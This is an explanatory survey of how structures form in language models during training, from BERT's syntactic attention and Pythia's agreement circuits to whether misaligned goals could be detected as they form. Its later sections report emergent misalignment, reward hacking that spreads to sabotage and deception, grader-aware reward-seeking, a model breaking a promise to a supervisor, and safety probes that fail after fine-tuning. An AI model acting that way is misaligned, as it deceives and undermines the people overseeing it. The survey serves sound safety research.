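A positive λ penalises attention between linked words, and a negative λ rewards it. Most penalised runs used a λ of 0.001. A text of 512 tokens has roughly 500 links, so if γ were 1 for each of them, the penalty would be about 0.5, which is large compared with a loss of about 2. The links came from an automatic parser, since nobody has parsed all of Wikipedia by hand.

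The table shows averages over three runs:

| Training | Loss, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 1.55 | 74% | 75% |
| Bonus throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 74% | 77% |
| Penalty throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 67% | 62% |
| Penalty for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 75% | 76% |

When the penalty was applied throughout training, neither the structure nor the sharp rise in grammatical accuracy appeared. The penalised model's BLiMP accuracy was 7 points below the normal model's after 100,000 steps and 13 points below after 300,000. The gap was widening, although Barez and colleagues describe the result as a delay. The penalised model still did better than guessing, so Chen and colleagues go a little too far in calling the structure necessary for handling complex grammar. They acknowledge that the model eventually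 learned other ways to represent some of the grammar.

The bonus made the structure form sooner and improved the loss early on, but models trained with it ended with the worst loss of all and no clear gain in grammar. At step 100,000, they scored 59% on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, compared with 74% for normal training. BERT apparently benefits from some of this structure, but forcing it to have more takes attention away from other things necessary for good performance.

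The penalty on syntactic attention also discourages BERT from attending to neighbouring words, because about half of the grammatical links in newspaper text join neighbours, as Hewitt and Manning's baseline showed. This alone could impair BERT's grammar. Chen and colleagues accept that the cause may be something closely associated with syntactic attention instead of syntactic attention itself, but whenever they shifted when it appeared, BERT's grammar still improved afterwards. Penalising attention between neighbours that have no grammatical link would be a useful control.

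### Two strategies that compete

The loss of the penalised models also dropped suddenly, but at around step 6,000, well before the big drop in normal training. For a short time these models had a lower loss than the other two kinds. Chen and colleagues conclude that the penalty let BERT learn a different strategy sooner.

To find out what the penalised model was relying on, the researchers cut out fragments of text of different lengths and hid one word in each. The model improved first on the longest fragments and only later on shorter ones. Its attention also depended less on how close a word was. The researchers think it was using the general content of a passage, with little regard for word order. In a text about cows and milking, for example, "farm" is a reasonable guess for a hidden noun wherever the noun appears. This evidence is only suggestive, because penalising attention to neighbours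 would push a model towards distant words anyway.

They then removed the penalty at different times:

| When the penalty ended | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before the early drop, for example at step 3,000 | The structure appeared sooner and more strongly than in normal training |
| During the early drop | The worst models on every measure |
| Long after the early drop | The structure never appeared suddenly, but the models were less damaged than those released during the drop |

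Brief suppression improved the loss at step 100,000 by 0.02. The improvement was statistically significant but small, raising the typical probability of a hidden word from about 17.0% to 17.4%. It may also be an overestimate, because the researchers tried several durations and chose 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest loss at step 100,000. The one-point gain on BLiMP was not significant, and the improvement in loss had disappeared by step 300,000.

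The better evidence for competition is that BERT did not suddenly acquire the structure once it had settled into the other strategy, even after the penalty was removed. One possible reason is that training changes a model only where its predictions are wrong. If BERT can already predict many of the hidden words from general content, the remaining errors do less to push its heads toward following grammar. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Naomi Saphra, one of the study's authors, similarly says that starting a model on simple tasks can lock it into easy solutions that work badly later.

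### Whether the jump depends on the measure

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many sudden gains in ability come from the way researchers score them. Suppose a model must add two numbers whose sum has five digits, and its chance of getting each digit right improves steadily:

| Chance of getting each digit right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
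|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting all five right | 3% | 8% | 17% | 33% | 59% |
| Average number of wrong digits | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

An ability that seems to take off when a researcher counts only perfect answers improves in a straight line when the researcher counts wrong digits instead. More than 92% of the abilities identified as sudden in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, were measured with one of two all-or-nothing scores: matching the right answer exactly, or picking the right option from a list.

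Schaeffer and colleagues compared models of different sizes, not checkpoints of one model, but their objection also applies to BERT. A BLiMP item counts as correct only if the model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The attachment score is also all-or-nothing, since the right word must have the highest attention weight, so a small change in a head's attention can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

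Chen and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with continuous measures. They replaced the attachment score with the average attention on the correct word. For BLiMP, they used p/(p + q), where p and q are the probabilities of the grammatical and the ungrammatical sentence. Both jumps remained. To rule out that the optimiser had just started taking bigger steps, they also plotted the curves against how far the parameters had moved, and still found both jumps.

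Schaeffer and colleagues object to nonlinear measures as well as discontinuous ones, so the continuous BLiMP measure does not fully answer them. When the odds in favour of the grammatical sentence go from 1:1 to 9:1, the measure rises from 0.5 to 0.9, but another ninefold improvement, to 81:1, adds only 0.09. Steady progress could therefore look like a jump followed by a plateau. The steep drop in the loss is more convincing, because the loss gives partial credit on every hidden word and Schaeffer and colleagues assume that it will fall smoothly.

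Others have found sudden changes even on continuous measures. According to *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), performance on two large knowledge tests rises sharply once a model's training loss falls below a certain value, even when the score is continuous. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained on addition with different random seeds fell into separate groups on a continuous measure. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises the cut-off that Schaeffer and colleagues used to count sudden abilities, because scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% in four successively larger models would fall far short of it.

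The jump may not be specific to one training setup, since a similar one occurred in a smaller BERT with four layers of eight heads. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, trained this model on fixed sets of 1,000 to 60,000 passages. On small sets, the model soon began to memorise the passages, and the syntactic structure did not develop. Above a certain set size, the structure appeared abruptly, at learning rates that differed by a factor of eight. The four most common grammatical relations all appeared at about the same set size.

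Catteau and colleagues also worked out mathematically why heads might specialise suddenly. In their simplified model, attention has to find one informative token among random ones. Part of that token's signal is constant, and another part randomly switches between positive and negative. Two identical heads can use the constant part, but to use the switching part, one head has to respond to the positive version and the other to the negative one. If there are too few training examples for the size of the model, the best solution ignores the switching part. Beyond a critical number of examples, the heads begin to differ. The difference grows gradually from zero, so its curve bends sharply at that point but doesn't jump. The researchers derive this transition for infinitely large models using a method from statistical physics, which they assume is valid here, and their simulations agree with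 its predictions. They regard the BERT results as support for a similar transition in real models, not proof.

### Other models and other random seeds

The same sequence occurs in models that predict the next word. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) applied nearly the same attachment score and penalty to small GPT-2 models. In two-layer models, the structure emerged abruptly between 16 and 64 million tokens, and BLiMP accuracy began a second rise at about 64 million. But its first rise had started at around 4 million tokens, so these models learned some grammar before they had the structure. In the Pythia models, the structure appeared at about 512 million tokens, and a sharp rise in BLiMP accuracy followed immediately. Penalising the structure in the GPT-2 models lowered BLiMP accuracy, and a penalty ten times as strong lowered it further.

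Attention patterns don't all appear suddenly or together. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked two other patterns in models with about a billion parameters. The pattern that lets a model continue a sequence from earlier in the text developed gradually, while attention to the first token, whatever it is, appeared in a sharp jump. One appeared after 10 to 20 times as many training tokens as the other.

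Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Syntax Specialization Emerges in Language Models*, measured grammatical specialisation in whole layers instead of attention heads. For each minimal pair, they subtracted a layer's activations on the ungrammatical sentence from those on the grammatical one. They then calculated how similar these differences were to one another:

```
specialisation = average similarity within one type of contrast
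                 − average similarity to other types
```

The result is high if a layer responds consistently to, for example, agreement errors, and differently to other errors. In GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters, it stayed near zero for the first 2 million tokens and then increased gradually. This is compatible with a sudden change in BERT's heads, because averaging over all the words in a sentence and many types of contrast could hide jumps in individual components.

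Duan and colleagues also describe a "critical period" between 2 and 16 million tokens, in which two models with different random seeds developed differently before converging. The evidence is weak because it comes from a single pair of models, and the average differences they report between the two, −0.02 early in training and 0.19 later, suggest the opposite. In people, a critical period is a time when a lack of experience does lasting damage, but the researchers withheld nothing from these models. The experiments with lifting BERT's penalty come closer to that idea.

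Comparing finished models is more informative. Specialisation followed almost the same pattern across layers in GPT-2 models with different seeds (a correlation of 0.98), but the pattern was less similar between GPT-2 and Pythia (0.66). But the most specialised neurons in two GPT-2 models overlapped by only 1.49%. Duan and colleagues conclude that the models reach similar grammatical ability through different internal circuits.

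That conclusion is stronger than the overlap supports. They selected about 5% of the neurons in each model, and two random selections of that size would share about 5% of their members. The overlap is thus no higher than chance, but we should expect that even if both models had the same circuit, because a neuron's number is arbitrary. Nothing in training would make neuron 500 do the same job in two models that started from different random parameters. Matching neurons by what they respond to would be a better test. The result does show that a list of important neurons from one training run is useless for finding the important neurons in another.

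### The case for studying training

Saphra thinks interpretability research focuses too much on finished models. In *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, Saphra compares this to explaining an animal without considering evolution, and warns that it makes it hard to tell a useful analysis from a pleasing story. A structure may be vestigial, meaning it developed early in training and no longer matters. In the interview with Quanta Magazine, Saphra gives the example of image-recognition networks, in which some neurons respond almost exclusively to one class of image, such as cats. These neurons look essential, but networks do better when researchers prevent them from forming.

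Ablation in a finished model doesn't fully solve this problem. Other parts may have adapted to a vestigial component, so that removing it disrupts them even though it contributes nothing useful itself. Researchers can instead watch a structure and an ability appear one after the other during training, then block the structure from the start of another run so that the rest of the model can develop without it. Saphra also recommends comparing many training runs. If a structure and a behaviour vary together across random seeds while everything else stays the same, they are probably connected.

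The BERT experiments support this approach, because the penalty revealed a connection between structure and grammar that the comparison across 25 seeds did not. But a penalty that lasts throughout training can't show whether BERT needs the structure only while it learns grammar or keeps using it afterwards. Finding out would require ablating the same heads in a normally trained model.

The main obstacle is lack of access. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies rarely let researchers see checkpoints from the middle of training, and that researchers see more than one training run of a large model even less often.

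## How the agreement circuit changes after the behaviour is stable

The Pythia models are an exception, because EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints from each training run. Yao and colleagues used these checkpoints to test whether the agreement circuit stays the same once a model has learned agreement. They followed pythia-1b, whose final circuit has 18 neurons and one head, and ten runs of pythia-410m, which has 24 layers of 16 heads each. Nine of the ten runs come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a collection of Pythia models trained with different random seeds.

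Each run lasted 143,000 steps of about two million tokens. At step 512, every model still preferred the singular verb whatever the subject was, so it got fewer than 2% of the minimal pairs right. By step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, the models had learned agreement:

| Model | Pairs right, step 2,000 | Pairs right, end | Agreement gap, step 2,000 | Agreement gap, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
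| pythia-410m (median of ten runs) | 96.9% | 91.7% | 3.35 | 3.39 |
| pythia-1b | 99.0% | 94.8% | 3.21 | 3.48 |

Accuracy fell slightly afterwards, which puzzles Yao and colleagues, but the average preference for the correct verb hardly changed. BERT's grammatical heads appeared shortly before the ability did, whereas much of the change inside the Pythia models came after it.

### Fewer neurons for the same behaviour

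To measure this change, Yao and colleagues ranked all the neurons at the subject by how strongly they seemed to support the correct verb. They then looked for the smallest group at the top of the ranking that has at least half of the full effect on both of their measures:

```
k50 = the smallest k for which
      necessity(top k neurons)   ≥ 50%  and
      sufficiency(top k neurons) ≥ 50%
```

Testing every k would take too long, so they tested powers of two and interpolated. For example, if the top 16 neurons reach 45% and the top 32 reach 55%, k50 is halfway between 16 and 32 on a logarithmic scale, or about 23.

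The table shows k50 at six checkpoints. The pythia-410m runs with seeds 3 and 4 have their own rows because their loss spiked during training.

| Run | Step 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-1b | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| pythia-410m, median of the other eight | 473 | 154 | 51 | 20 | 16 | 14 |
| pythia-410m, seed 3 | 491 | 68 | 35 | 14 | 12 | 30 |
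| pythia-410m, seed 4 | 446 | 357 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |

In a typical run, the number of neurons that accounted for half of the control over agreement fell from several hundred to about 20, while the model's behaviour stayed much the same. In one run, the number ended at six. Most of the neurons that remained had mattered before. In pythia-1b, all 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000 were among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the final set of 31.

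The decline did not happen in every run. Seeds 2 and 9 had no loss spikes, but their k50 rose late in training, from 23 to 48 and from 36 to 58. These two runs also ended with the weakest leading attention heads of the ten, which suggests that agreement was spread more widely in general. With a stricter threshold of 70%, the results are similar overall, but in pythia-1b the number of neurons rises again at the end. Yao and colleagues think this is because the final circuit also relies on neurons at the last word before the verb, which k50 does not count.

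When neurons are ranked at all positions, their contribution also becomes concentrated in fewer of them during training. At step 2,000, the top 16 neurons provided 12% of the necessity and 18% of the sufficiency that the top 1,024 added to the heads, compared with 52% and 65% at the end of training. Neurons with small individual contributions therefore accounted for much more of the total early in training, when there may not yet have been a readable circuit for agreement.

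The loss spikes had a more drastic effect. Van der Wal and colleagues had already identified seeds 3 and 4 as the only outliers among their 50 runs because of their poor benchmark scores. Yao and colleagues found that k50 jumped exactly when the loss spiked, around step 83,000 in seed 3 and step 123,000 in seed 4. None of the 12 neurons in seed 3's set at step 50,000 was in its final set, and in seed 4 only one of 35 was. Seed 4 also lost much of its ability and had to relearn agreement. Seed 3 did not, so measuring its agreement accuracy would not have revealed that the model had replaced the neurons responsible.

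### From layer 15 to layer 13

The attention heads changed more than the neurons did. Here are the scores of the three main heads in pythia-1b, using the lower of necessity and sufficiency:

| Step | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42.5% | 48.4% | below 2% |
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | below 4% |
| 5,000 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
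| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

When the model first learned agreement, two heads in layer 15 accounted for nearly all of the circuit's effect, and the layer 13 head that dominates the final circuit contributed almost nothing. That head became the largest contributor somewhere between steps 8,000 and 18,000.

Yao and colleagues also worked out which head each of the 32 highest-ranked neurons fed at each checkpoint. They swapped a neuron's activation, measured the effect on the verb, and repeated the swap while preventing one head from passing on the change. If the swap moves the model 6% of the way to the other verb, but only 1% with the head blocked, most of the neuron's effect goes through that head. Early in training, the neurons worked mainly through head 7 in layer 15. Later, many worked through both that head and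 the one in layer 13, and by the end most worked mainly through the layer 13 head. Neurons after the heads similarly switched which head they responded to.

The leading head was also the same at step 2,000 and at the end of training in four of the ten pythia-410m runs. In three runs the final leading head was in an earlier layer, in two it was in a later layer, and in one it was a different head in the same layer. None of the runs kept the same top three heads, and neither did pythia-1b. This change could be minor, because the third head may do very little. In pythia-1b, the third head scored 7% at step 2,000, and a different third head scored 6% at the end.

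### Components and algorithms

The heads in a circuit can change while its method stays the same. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked circuits for four tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that heads swap roles. In Pythia-160M, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, while other heads maintained the model's performance. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair may help, but did not test this.

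They concluded that the algorithm stays the same even when the heads implementing it change. For the task of completing a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John", they split the mechanism into three steps: detecting which name is repeated, directing attention away from it, and promoting the other name. At each checkpoint, they measured what share of each step's effect came from the expected kind of head. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and they did not shift dramatically once the circuit had formed.

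Both studies found that components change while behaviour stays stable. They don't conflict over the algorithm, because Tigges and colleagues tested its stability only on the name task. For agreement, they compared which heads and whole neuron layers were in the circuit at different checkpoints, which cannot show whether the algorithm stayed the same. Yao and colleagues did not test this directly either.

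Their data suggest that the answer depends on how finely one describes the procedure. In outline, pythia-1b detects, copies and uses the subject's number in the same way at step 2,000 and at the end of training, but some details changed. The early heads took the number almost entirely from the subject, whereas the later head increasingly took it from the preposition as well. Between step 18,000 and the end, the effect of what this head took from the subject rose from 0.32 to 0.38, while the effect of what it took from the preposition rose from 0.04 to 0.18.

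The other change is at the last word, where the largest estimated effect of any single neuron rose from 0.01 at step 2,000 to 0.69 at the end of training. Layer 15 is the last layer, so little processing can follow its heads, but neurons in layers 14 and 15 can process the output of a head in layer 13. The model may have gone from copying grammatical number almost directly into its prediction to passing it through specialised neurons first.

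Features changed too. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied agreement in the middle layer of pythia-1b with a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for several checkpoints. This let them estimate how a feature's importance is divided between 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens:

| What the feature detects | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
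|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 53% | 33% | 15% |
| Plural nouns for people | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Prepositions | 0% | 1% | 99% |

Accuracy was flat after 4 billion tokens (about step 2,000), but new features kept becoming important. The important features generally shifted from particular words and word pieces towards grammatical categories. The late preposition feature fits Yao and colleagues' finding that the main head came to use the preposition, although nobody has shown that the two are connected. Bayazit and colleagues labelled the features by hand and estimated their effects instead of measuring each one by ablation.

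Circuits for other behaviours show similar turnover. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* compares early and final versions of the set of heads that lets a model continue a sequence from earlier in the text. In three models, only about a third of the heads that appeared in either version appeared in both. Some of the early heads no longer mattered, but others had taken on a different role that the mechanism still needed, so a head can seem to leave a circuit and still be necessary. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) also found rapid turnover in circuits for recalling facts when training continued on text similar to the original training text.

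There is at least one counterexample. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tracked five sequence-continuing heads in a 124-million-parameter model as its training switched from one collection of web text to another. All five kept their role for the next 8,000 steps.

### Why the circuit reorganises

Yao and colleagues hypothesise that the early circuit forms partly by chance, from whatever features are useful for agreement when the model starts learning it. They suggest that this diffuse circuit then helps a sparser, more specialised one form. They acknowledge that they have not explained why the circuit comes to use fewer neurons or why its heads change.

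The overlap between neuron sets is consistent with a scaffold, since the later neurons mostly come from the earlier, larger group. Seed 3 fits less well, because after its loss spike it became sparse again with a set that contained none of the old 12 neurons. Yao and colleagues take the outliers as a sign that models are generally pushed towards sparsity once they have learned agreement. That pressure could produce a sparse circuit whether or not the earlier circuit helped to build it.

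They also compare the process to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and later replaces this solution with a sparser one that works on new examples. But pythia-1b already got 99% of the test pairs right at step 2,000, so its early circuit was not failing the way a memorised solution does. Better agreement on such sentences can't have driven the change. The final circuit might do better on rarer constructions, or it might free neurons for other tasks, but neither idea has been tested. An experiment like the one on BERT could test the scaffold hypothesis by suppressing the two early heads from the start of training. If the sparse circuit still formed on schedule, the early circuit would not be a necessary scaffold.

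### Detectors that expire

Unchanged behaviour is not evidence of an unchanged mechanism. Suppose a developer had built a detector at step 5,000 that uses the output of head 7 in layer 15 to predict which verb pythia-1b will choose. The head scored 51% then and 4% at the end of training, but a grammar test would have shown little difference. The detector might still find the subject's number in the head's output, even though intervening on the head would barely affect the verb.

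Finished models change too, since developers often train them further. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested how this affects probes that flag harmful requests, personal information and other safety-relevant properties. Duan trained the probes on two models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, then updated the models in twelve ways without changing the probes. Duan scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and counted a fall of 0.05 or more as a big drop.

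Storing the model's parameters less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run, caused a big drop in only 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning, or training the model further on a narrower set of examples, caused a big drop in 43% to 54% of cases. Probes for personal information were the most fragile. Across all updates, they had big drops in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for the probes that distinguish safe prompts from similar-looking unsafe ones.

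Retraining the probes on the updated model recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still there but in a different direction. In a set of 111 cases that needed repair, realigning the new activations with the old ones fixed every case without labelled examples. These probes read the running total to which every component adds its output, so a change of heads may affect them less than it would affect a detector tied to one head.

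Other results are more mixed. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a fixed probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during the model's reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Refitting the probe at each checkpoint prevented only about half of the loss. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports losses of 8 to 10 percentage points after a small model received extra training in refusing requests, and that anchoring the activations substantially reduced these losses. However, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes can carry over to a successor model even though its internal representation has rotated.

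Some detectors therefore keep working, but their builders can't assume they will. Duan recommends rechecking them by default after any fine-tuning. Rechecking requires labelled examples of whatever the detector is supposed to catch, even when repairing the detector does not.

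## Whether the formation of goals could be detected during training

Chen and colleagues could connect BERT's grammatical ability to an earlier change inside the model because they had saved checkpoints and a measure taken in advance from linguists' dependency trees, syntactic attention rose before grammatical accuracy did, and they tested with an intervention whether one caused the other.

Even so, they detected the change only in hindsight. Their formula for dating a jump requires checkpoints from after the jump, and the second change followed the first so closely that someone watching the run would have had little time to react.

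A developer would need the same four things to catch an unwanted goal as it formed. Checkpoints are the easiest to get, since the developer can save as many as storage allows. The other three, including the measure, are harder.

### Measuring something nobody can annotate

A linguist can mark the subject of a sentence, but nobody can mark a model's goal in the same way from its behaviour, because different goals can produce the same behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives the example of a game-playing program that earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right. Someone who watched it only in training could not have told whether its goal was to collect the coin or to reach the right-hand end.

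Researchers therefore measure narrower things that might accompany a goal. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) studied emergent misalignment, in which GPT-4o, after being fine-tuned to write insecure code or give bad advice on a topic such as car maintenance, also starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. The OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and compared each feature's average activation on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most, by adding that feature's direction to the model's activations.

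Ten features stood out. The strongest, called the "toxic persona" feature, is most active in ordinary text on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the misaligned models.

They started from known misbehaviour to find this feature. In a variant of the first step, they compared activations on the fine-tuning data, without the prompts that bring out the misbehaviour. The toxic persona feature was still among the top 100, but a person would have had to pick it out of that list. That may be difficult, because *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that most of the features that change in such models have no apparent connection to alignment. Many respond to particular tokens or to the structure of a conversation. A few relevant categories,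 including sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, did increase in every model.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) comes closer to defining a measure in advance. It extracts persona directions before any misaligned model exists, then intervenes on them to test whether they cause the misalignment, with random directions as a control. This is similar to having the dependency trees before training BERT, except that the trees cover every sentence, while the persona directions cover one known way for a model to go wrong.

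### Whether the inside changes before the behaviour

Wang and colleagues also have the best-known evidence that an internal measure can give a warning before behaviour does. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples each and varied the share of bad ones:

| Bad examples | Share at which the toxic persona feature clearly increased | Share at which misaligned answers appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 5% | 75% |
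| Subtly wrong health advice | 5% | 25% |

When 5% of the examples were bad, the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. A developer who checked the feature would have noticed a problem with the data that the test missed.

But each share of bad data in this experiment was used to train a separate model, which was measured only at the end of fine-tuning, so the results do not show how the feature changes during training. Nothing suggests that the model with 5% bad data was on its way to becoming misaligned. To show that the feature gives advance warning, someone would have to measure it at successive checkpoints of a run that ends in misalignment and find that it increases before the first malicious answers.

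The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems, although that model scored 0% on the same test. Wang and colleagues found more deception and more sabotage of oversight in this model when they used other tests, so its behaviour had already changed. The feature was useful for detecting a change that one test missed, but it did not predict that change.

Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment in much smaller models. According to Wang and colleagues, a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying coherent 99% of the time. Turner and colleagues also report a sharp transition during fine-tuning, which is easier to pinpoint in time than a gradual drift but leaves less time to act. Such a transition can be predicted from the model's internals only if something measurable changes there first.

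Frontier developers also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, an automated grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks they could pass by cheating. As the models learned to cheat, they also became more misaligned on unrelated tests, including some that gave them opportunities for sabotage. Cheating could therefore be a warning sign, and developers can count instances of it without looking inside the model. The link may not be general, because open models trained similarly have become misaligned less consistently.

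The closest result to the BERT finding in a frontier model concerns awareness of the grader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, reports that this awareness increases during training. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary of the evidence, probes show that the model represents tasks that are easy to cheat on differently from other tasks. This difference grows over training, as does the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. Steering against the model's representation of the grader changes the model's behaviour and lowers the reward it earns.

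This case meets more of the conditions than any other, with an internal measure, several points in training and an intervention. However, these results don't establish that the representation grew before the behaviour changed. The intervention is also weaker than the one on BERT. Steering shows that the representation affects the model's current behaviour, whereas Chen and colleagues blocked the structure from the start to see what would fail to develop. Awareness of a grader also isn't a goal, just as a student can know that an exam counts and still want to learn the subject.

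### Reward-seeking in one training run

To separate awareness from motivation, Højmark and colleagues asked what a model does when it believes that the grader rewards something other than what the model's developers want. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

The researchers could not state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise a test. Instead, they made two copies of a checkpoint and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The documents never show a model acting on either preference. If each copy writes code in the style its grader rewards, the grader's preference outweighs the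 users'.

An earlier version of the method that mentioned only one party had failed, because models responded as if the others would want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method generally identified the right party, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

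They then applied the method to four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. They made 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover three features of coding style and every pairing of four parties. The fourth party was an invented EU law. Across 14 coding tests, the average preference for the grader over each of the others increased during the run. Preferences among the other three changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints weren't just absorbing the documents better.

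A second experiment involved honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then can finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise. The last column, calculated from these rates, is how many times higher the odds of breaking it are when the model believes that the grader rewards finishing the task:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
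|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

A developer who saw only the 9% might think the late checkpoint is more honest than the early one. Reading the models' reasoning might not correct this impression. On other tests for reward-seeking, both checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts. OpenAI researchers also reported in March 2026 that, by the end of this kind of training, reasoning about tests and graders could be so elaborate that they struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in an alignment test.

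This is good evidence that a motive-like tendency grew during training, and the measure was specified before the checkpoints were examined. But the measure is behavioural, so it detects reward-seeking that already exists and does not reveal which parts of the model are responsible. Four checkpoints are also too few to show when the tendency began.

The result may not hold for other models. Højmark and colleagues note that they studied a single run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Either Olmo's training did not produce reward-seeking or the documents did not work on Olmo. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model would be ambiguous in this way, because they needed many attempts to get the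 documents right.

### Predicting which traits will spread

Next-word training directly rewards a model for learning grammar on almost every sentence, because grammar helps it predict words. Reinforcement learning scores the outcome, so anything that tends to accompany a good outcome becomes more common, whether or not the developer wanted it.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to study how traits spread in a population. If the answers themselves stay the same and training only changes how often the model gives each one, the equation is

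```
change in share = covariance(weight, trait) / average weight
```

An answer's weight is the factor by which training raises its probability, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader. Of these, 80% pass the tests, compared with 50% of the others. If passing answers get a weight of 2 and failing ones a weight of 1, then

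```
average weight, with the trait      = 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1     = 1.8
average weight, without the trait   = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1     = 1.5
average weight, all answers         = 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.56

change in share = 0.2 × (1.8 − 1.56) / 1.56 = 0.031
```

One update raises the trait's share from 20% to about 23%, and ten updates would raise it to 61%, although the grader never rewarded the trait itself. The paper's first experiment confirms this effect in a simple artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions per prompt. Traits that correlated positively with reward became more common, and those that correlated negatively became rarer.

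Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. A toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the same hypothesis. A trick that works on one kind of task is reinforced only on that task, while thinking about the grader can be reinforced on all of them. With enough variety, such thinking outcompetes the narrower tricks even if it is very rare at first.

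A developer could use these equations to work out which traits to watch for before they become common, which none of the experiments above makes possible. But someone must be able to recognise the trait in an answer, and it must occur often enough to measure. In the example, the odds of the trait grow by a fifth with each update. If it started in one answer out of 100,000, it would take about 38 updates to reach 1% and only another 25 to reach half. Someone who tested 100 answers at a time would probably see nothing for most of the first 38 updates, then an apparently sudden change, even though the pressure was constant.

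### Changes hidden in a smooth curve

Sudden changes can also add up to a smooth curve. A model's loss is an average over many abilities, and if each improves abruptly at a different time, the average declines steadily. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method for finding such changes without deciding in advance what to look for.

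POLCA splits the loss in two ways. It follows each training example separately, and it divides every change in that example's loss among different directions in which the model's parameters moved:

```
change along a direction ≈ slope of the loss × distance moved
                           + a correction for curvature
```

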